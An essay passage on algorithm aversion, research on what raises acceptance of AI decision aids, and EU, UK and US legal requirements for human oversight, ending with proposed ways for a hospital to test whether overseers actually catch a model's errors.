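"Algorithm aversion" has since become a loose term. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) applies it to anyone who rejected correct advice in an aircraft identification task. By this measure, the rate was 45.1% in a sample of the general public and 44.4% in one from the United States Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But these rates alone don't show an aversion to algorithms, because people might reject the same advice from another person.

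*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers an explanation for why some studies find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than a person and that the decision doesn't need to account for individual circumstances.

| Context | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
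|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable, and individual treatment seems unnecessary | 0.27 in favour of AI | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| All other contexts | 0.50 in favour of people | 0.37 to 0.63 |

Both preferences are moderate. If one randomly chosen participant rated the AI and another rated a person, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time with an effect of 0.27. With an effect of 0.50 in the other direction, the person would get the higher rating about 64% of the time.

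According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large data sets but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. People therefore tend to resist AI in many critical applications, even where it is more accurate. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people want to be seen as distinct from others and feel that AI can't grasp their personal situation.

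This feeling is sometimes justified, as with Meehl's broken leg, but more often it isn't. A doctor who asks about the patient's circumstances can help in both cases, by finding the facts that matter and explaining why the others don't.

The meta-analysis, though, compares AI with people rather than AI alone with AI under human supervision, so it doesn't test whether involving a doctor raises acceptance. It also found that responses to AI were more favourable in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so favourable survey answers may not predict use.

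A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). They argue that this resistance is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Most experiments show a system's performance at a single moment, which may be one source of the artefact. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 905 participants in which the preference for people over AI shrank when both improved over time. One of the tasks was tattoo design, so the finding may not apply in a hospital.

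### A little control over the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best evidence that involvement raises acceptance. Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, after learning that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

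| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |

The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory, including a group who saw every forecast and could use it as they liked. The second had 816 participants online. Participants who could change the forecasts made smaller errors on average than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

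The size of the permitted change made almost no difference. Moving a forecast by two percentiles has very little effect when the typical error is 17.5, yet such slight control raised use by about 20 percentage points. People with a limit of two percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

In these two experiments, participants chose before they had seen how the model performed on the task. A third experiment, with 818 participants, tested whether the benefit would last after they had seen its performance. Researchers assigned each participant a method for making ten forecasts. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. Participants were about as satisfied with limited adjustments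 as with unlimited ones, and the limits led to more accurate forecasts in the second round.

These results strongly support the premise, at least among people who use a forecast themselves. But the model forecast better than the participants, so anything that made them use it was likely to improve their forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use an earlier participant's forecasts if they could modify them, even though that participant had no expertise and the forecasts weren't especially good.

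### Control over how the model is built

A person with control over the result can change the model's output for a particular case. A person with control over how the model is built helps choose the data, features or learning algorithm, but may have no power over any single output. Evidence about the first kind of control doesn't automatically apply to the second, which is closer to what Holzinger and other supporters of interactive machine learning have in mind.

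Letting people choose a system's training algorithm seems to reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this among the main remedies and credits it to Cheng and Chouldechova (2023). *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that forecasters who can select the model and its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its output. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best one.

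Fewer changes would usually be an advantage, since people's adjustments to statistical forecasts often make them worse. Giving doctors control over how a model is built also suits critical applications, because a hospital can test the finished model before using it on patients but can't test in advance the changes each doctor will make to its forecasts. But only a few doctors can help build a model, so any acceptance that depends on having taken part won't extend to the rest, including those who join the hospital later.

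Helping to build a model by correcting its mistakes can make people trust it less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants to use a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who gave corrective feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when their feedback improved it. The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found the same in a task with an objectively correct answer. Spotting a tumour in an image is such a task, even if doctors disagree about how to treat it.

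A likely explanation is that people who have to correct errors pay more attention to them, much as Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing its results. A hospital that asks its radiologists to correct a model could then end up with a better model that they trust less. Their lower opinion may be closer to the truth, for example if they first thought the model was 95% accurate and it was really 85%. Even so, the loss of trust contradicts the assumption that people who help to improve a system will think better of it.

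The forecasting experiments may have turned out differently because people could change the result that determined their own bonus. They could immediately fix what they saw as a mistake, whereas someone who gives feedback has to hope the system will do better next time. The studies also measured different things, and a person can trust a model less and still choose to use it.

### Does acceptance follow accuracy?

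Raising acceptance would be fairly safe if people accepted good systems and rejected bad ones. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) used an online game about drilling for oil to test whether people do this. A player clicks on 25 squares of a map and after each click learns how much oil was there. Drilling in a forest square also carries an environmental cost. In the main experiments, 435 participants played three maps each, most of them with a system that suggested where to drill. The researchers varied the accuracy of its suggestions.

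| Accuracy of the system | Median score per click, system alone | Median score per click, player with system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 70 |
| Medium | 48 | 75 |
| High | 74 | 77 |

Players clicked closer to the system's suggestions when the system was more accurate. With the low-accuracy system, their choices after the first click were about as far from its suggestions as two random points on the map would be from each other, so they were effectively ignoring it.

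Players' stated acceptance changed much less. They answered eight survey questions about matters such as confidence, trust and safety, worth up to 40 points in total. Most players' totals were between 20 and 30, and the median differed by less than five points between the three levels of accuracy. High scores were more common for the more accurate systems, but many people expressed moderate acceptance of a system whose advice they had ignored.

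Solans and colleagues infer that users may not notice when a system malfunctions. That is possible, but the clicks suggest that these players had noticed, at least well enough to stop following it. They may have chosen neutral survey answers. With eight questions scored from 1 to 5, answering "3" throughout gives 24 points, which is in the range most players chose. Either way, a hospital shouldn't take a moderately favourable survey as evidence that its system works.

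The game also showed players the result of every decision within seconds, and critical work often lacks such quick feedback. Without it, people's actual use of a system may depend as little on its accuracy as the survey answers did.

### Professionals, patients and the public

Professionals have been slow to use statistical aids. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% of whom used algorithms for clinical predictions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts. Experts sometimes have good reason to resist, but in a 1986 study that Dietvorst and colleagues also mention, people with more expertise relied less on an algorithm and performed worse as a result.

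*An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition* claims that doctors will reject systems that can't justify their decisions, but its experiments are about labelling medical texts and don't test this claim. It also observes that medical professionals label texts diligently only when the material matches their current interests. So involvement depends on doctors being willing to take part, and a hospital can't assume that they will want to spend their own time correcting a model.

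In *Enhancing Decision Support in Construction through Industrial AI*, Khanna, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype for building sites to 19 people, ten of them students. Participants rated it highest for safety and lower for trust than for other qualities. The survey was small and participants saw only a demonstration, so the results can't show whether site managers would use the system at work.

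The Kenyan studies are more informative because they recorded what clinicians did. Every clinician could overrule the tool from the start, but they resolved more of its warnings only after the clinics coached them and made the tool faster. Being able to overrule it was therefore not enough to make them use it.

National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* reports that patients often prefer a human doctor to an AI that identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they think medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances. Patients may also think less of a doctor who uses an algorithm. In research that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A hospital that persuades its doctors to use a model could therefore lose some of its patients' confidence.

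People's reactions also depend on whether the decision goes in their favour, according to research summarised in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (2026). A survey of satisfied patients is therefore a weak test of legitimacy. Asking people whom a hospital sent home or a court detained would be more informative.

### What people say would change their minds

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 American and other online participants about ten possible uses of AI.

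About half of them judged AI in professional roles, such as lawyer or teacher, and the rest judged personal health tools. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

| Use | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice before a consultation | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

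The public's acceptance of a system is different from a user's. For example, many participants had no objection to the telemarketer system existing but didn't want to deal with it themselves.

Participants also described what would change their minds. How well the system works came up in 53.3% of answers, its effects on society (such as lost jobs) in 42.3%, and how people would use it in 31.8%. The third category includes both human supervision and misuse. One participant, for example, would accept an AI that screens applications for government support as long as it doesn't make the decisions. So some people do make human involvement a condition, but performance was a more common one. A language model sorted the answers into these categories, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on some of them, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

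Some objections had nothing to do with results. For the AI teacher, 30% of the explanations appealed to a rule, for example that children need a human being. Neither a more accurate system nor a human supervisor whom the children never meet would satisfy someone who holds this view.

### When acceptance makes decisions worse

Higher acceptance improves decisions only if the system is good and people use it well. Suppose 32% of doctors use a model they can't adjust and 76% use one they can, the same rates as in the first forecasting experiment. Suppose also, with invented error rates, that doctors are wrong in 20% of cases by themselves. A good model is wrong in 15% of cases, or 16% after the doctors' small adjustments, and a poor model is wrong in 25%, or 24% after adjustments. Letting doctors adjust the model then lowers the overall error rate from 18.4% to about 17% if the model is good,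 but raises it from 21.6% to about 23% if the model is poor.

| Model | Average error if doctors can't adjust it | Average error if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| Poor | 21.6% | 23.0% |

Control does more good than harm with the good model, even though the doctors' adjustments make its predictions worse. With the poor model, the adjustments improve the predictions, but the average error still rises because many more doctors use the model. This assumes that doctors would adopt a poor model as readily as a good one. The oil-drilling players didn't follow poor advice for long, but they saw the result of every click. Where nobody sees the results, nominal control could keep a poor system in use for years.

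Other ways of increasing acceptance carry the same risk. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The approaches they recommend testing further include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate, so both could increase the use of a bad one.

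Good use and acceptance can also conflict. In the experiments on reflection prompts, the designs that best stopped people from following wrong advice were the ones they liked least. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred might pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

### Consent and accountability

Supporters of human involvement can reply that acceptance matters even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably help her, and doctors respect her refusal because it's her body, not because she is better at predicting the outcome. Similarly, a defendant has an interest in putting his case to someone who can change the decision and has to answer for it. He would lose that opportunity if the court replaced its judge with a slightly more accurate formula.

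This is a good argument for involving people even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. It gives no reason to expect better decisions, which is the conclusion the premise was meant to support. The loss of accuracy still matters because the patients it affects have interests too. In the earlier example, a doctor with a model made two fewer correct decisions per 100 than the model alone, and those two patients might have preferred the more accurate procedure.

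The argument also requires the human to have real influence over the decision. Forecasters accepted a model when they could adjust its output by only two percentiles, but a judge who could change a risk score by only two points couldn't give a defendant a meaningful hearing. If a hospital tells patients that a doctor reviews every recommendation, but she has ten seconds for each and almost never changes one, their acceptance is based on a false belief about what she does. A fairer test would be to tell patients how long the review takes and how often it changes the decision, and ask whether they still accept the system.

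## Human oversight as a legal requirement

A hospital may promise patients that a doctor will review an AI model's output, but the doctor may spend only ten seconds on it before clicking to approve. Similarly, legislators can require an organisation to appoint someone to oversee a model, but they can't make that person notice its mistakes. The main rules in Europe, Britain and the United States set different tests for human involvement, and passing them has different consequences.

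### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act splits the work between the provider, who develops or sells a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its current wording, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

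- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The second item requires only awareness. In a trial described earlier, physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy were still influenced by a language model's wrong advice, so an overseer could be aware of automation bias and still show it. The word "effectively" sets a higher standard, but the article gives no method for measuring effectiveness.

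The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both. But if 5% of false matches look so similar that every checker confirms them, about 5% get through, and the second check only halves the number of errors. According to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two checkers may work for the same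 organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the settings where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

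The duties apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged triage model from early 2027 without ever having to meet Articles 14 and 26.

The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers is unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

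There is still little official guidance on how to oversee a system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) mainly explains which systems count as high-risk and promises separate guidelines on the duties. Even the final guidelines won't be binding. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission says in the draft that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. For example, an employer can't avoid the rules by having a manager sign off an AI system's ranking of job applicants.

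The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described this guidance as a draft in November 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the first harmonised standard for the Act, which concerns quality management rather than oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline that works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest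 the decision.

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid the rule by hiring a clerk to approve everything the computer proposes. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a company can also split the process, so that one firm calculates a score and another makes the decision.

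In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case in which one company produced a credit score and another decided whether to lend. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

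The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Credit scores used this way are lawful only under one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law supplied one.

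The CJEU did not specify a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not necessarily indicate strong reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. The score changes few decisions if loan officers would have refused 93% of the same applicants without seeing it, but nearly half if they would have refused only 50%. To find out which is the case, the bank would have to compare decisions made with and without the score, as the Wisconsin bail trial did.

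Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, but the campaign group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council had dropped the change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, and talks with the Parliament will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position. The present wording applies in the meantime.

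### Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how much time, information or authority a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

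The definition is more explicit than the EU's, but the rule that uses it is less strict. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so they cover most hospital decisions about patients. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after the UK left the EU.

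In 2016, the US Congress decided that some medical decision support software is not a medical device, which exempts it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so the mammography systems described earlier remain under FDA regulation.

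In its current guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how they validated it. Software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The FDA previously treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the revision, it no longer intends to enforce this when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

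The FDA's test concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, but the clinician might not do it in practice. The physicians in the dermatology study could check the model's sources, yet a plausible citation often led them to accept a wrong answer.

| Rule | Test | Consequence of passing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people can understand, override and stop the system | The system remains high-risk but meets one of the requirements for its use |
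| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is not solely automated | The restriction on automated decisions doesn't apply |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person is meaningfully involved | The rules for solely automated decisions don't apply |
| FDA guidance | A clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation | The software may escape regulation as a device if it meets the other conditions |

In the last three rows, an organisation avoids other obligations by showing that a person is involved, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what the person does. The AI Act gives it less reason to exaggerate, because the system stays high-risk regardless of who reviews its output.

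### Reasons for the duty

Accountability is the most common reason for requiring human oversight. If a judge signs the order, the defendant knows who made the decision and a higher court can ask for her reasons. But the person who signs can also be blamed for the failures of a system she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The AI Act offers some protection by requiring that overseers have authority and support.

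A right to contest a decision can give the reviewer information that routine review would miss. A clerk who checks a loan refusal works from much the same file as the model used. An applicant who can give her point of view may tell him that the unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name, which is the kind of private information that makes human judgement useful. The right helps only people who know about it and have time to use it, so it can't replace checks on everyone else's decisions.

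The argument from dignity is that people deserve a hearing before someone who can change the decision. This argument holds even if that person makes at least as many errors as a model.

Finally, a person may notice a failure that nobody foresaw, as the Allegheny call workers did in effect when a software fault corrupted their scores. An ordinary trial would probably miss this benefit because such failures are rare. Suppose an overseer normally adds two errors per 1,000 cases by overriding good advice. An agency with 10,000 cases a year then has 100 extra errors in five years. If one software fault in that period would cause 300 wrong decisions and the overseer prevents half of them, she prevents more errors than she adds. A program that raises an alarm when too many inputs are zero might prevent more of them at lower cost, but only for faults its developers had imagined.

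### Green's objection

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

He argues that all three depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Restricting solely automated decisions does little if officials defer to the algorithm anyway. The power to override helps only if they can tell when to use it, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think they can. Requiring meaningful involvement doesn't fix this either, because the usual remedies, such as explanations and training, haven't reliably made people better at spotting errors.

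His second objection is that the duty can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The vendor can give the same answer, much as SCHUFA did when it said its customers made the decisions. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although she had little chance of preventing it.

Green would therefore move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. The burden of proof would fall on the agency instead of on the people harmed by its errors.

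### Replies to Green

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining the decision to the person affected, taking responsibility for it, or slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. They want legislators to state the intended purpose and give the person in the loop what they need to serve it. This is a good defence of human oversight where the purpose is dignity or explanation, but not of Article 14. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who can't detect errors contributes little to that.

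In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes building distrust of overseers into the rules, for example by limiting how long they serve and having them decide in groups. This extends Green's proposal more than it rebuts it. It also shows a weakness in that proposal, since the officials and citizens who review an algorithm can make mistakes too.

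Waiting for evidence also has a drawback, because an agency without an algorithm still makes decisions, usually by unaided judgement, which has a poor record against formulas. If a tool would prevent 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 and the agency handles 10,000 cases a year, a year spent gathering evidence before introducing it would result in 200 wrong decisions that the tool would have prevented. This is a serious objection to demanding full proof in advance, but not to demanding evidence. The agency could introduce the tool for a randomly chosen half of its staff, as the Kenyan clinics did, which would halve the harm from waiting and produce better evidence than a laboratory study.

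The AI Act requires effective oversight before a system goes on the market, but it falls short of what Green wants because providers assess their own compliance for most uses in Annex III. Public bodies must describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, but a description isn't evidence that the measures work. Governance specialists told the privacy association IAPP, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that oversight isn't meant to catch every problem and depends on the overseer's literacy, training and authority. These qualities are only indirect signs that the overseer will catch an error.

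### Showing that an overseer can do the job

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets checklists, which are cheap but may miss whether oversight works, against experiments, which cost more and have to fit each setting. A hospital could tick every item in Article 14 for an overseer who has never caught a mistake. To find out whether she can, it needs to know how many of the model's errors she corrects and how many of its correct answers she spoils. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, she improves on the model alone only when

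share of errors corrected × model's error rate > share of correct answers spoiled × (1 − model's error rate)

For an overseer who corrects 60% of the model's errors, the limits are as follows.

| Model's error rate | Share of correct answers she can spoil before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

An overseer who changes 2% of correct answers to wrong ones is therefore useful with the first two models and harmful with the third. A hospital that installs a better model has to test its overseers again, even if their skill has not changed.

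The most direct way to measure the first share is for the hospital to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, record whether the overseer corrects them, and reveal each one before anyone acts on it. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted errors should resemble the model's actual mistakes and include missed findings and corrupted data as well as false alarms.

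Planted errors also have to be rare, because people search harder when they expect mistakes. Suppose an overseer reviews 50 cases a day and the model is wrong in one case in 100. Planting one error every four days increases the number of errors she sees by half, which is already a lot, and it takes 120 working days to plant 30. If she corrects 24 of them, her correction rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. That is precise enough to identify very poor oversight, but not to rank two good overseers.

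Override records cost much less and can reveal some failures by themselves. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the overseer overrides it in 2%, she has corrected at most 40% of its errors. If she overrides it in 20%, at least three-quarters of her overrides replaced a correct answer. When the override rate is between these two, the hospital needs to know which overrides were right, so it should record the model's output, her decision, her reason and the eventual outcome. Article 26 requires it to keep only the logs that the system generates automatically, which may not include her reasons.

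The hospital can also use the time spent on each case to detect ineffective review, although spending enough time doesn't prove that the review is effective. An overseer with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If reading a file takes five minutes, she can't be reading every file in full. Average times can hide differences between cases, so the hospital should also check whether she spends longer on those where the model turns out to be wrong.

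The overseer's power to stop the system needs to be tested separately. An overseer who notices only 5% of faulty outputs does little to protect individual patients, but if a fault affects every case, she has a 95% chance of noticing at least one bad output within about 60 cases. Stopping the system then depends on her recognising that the fault is general, knowing whom to call and having permission to halt a service her colleagues rely on. A hospital can test this with an unannounced drill on test data, counting how many cases go through before someone stops the system.

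None of these tests replaces a comparison with the model alone. For that comparison, the hospital needs the model's original recommendations and outcomes that it can observe whatever the overseer decided. If a decision prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a court denies bail, the comparison requires a randomised trial or independent experts who judge a sample of cases without knowing whether the overseer or the model made each decision. If the model alone does better, the hospital may still keep the overseer so that patients have someone who can hear their objections. It should then give her enough time to hear them and stop counting her as a safeguard against the model's errors.
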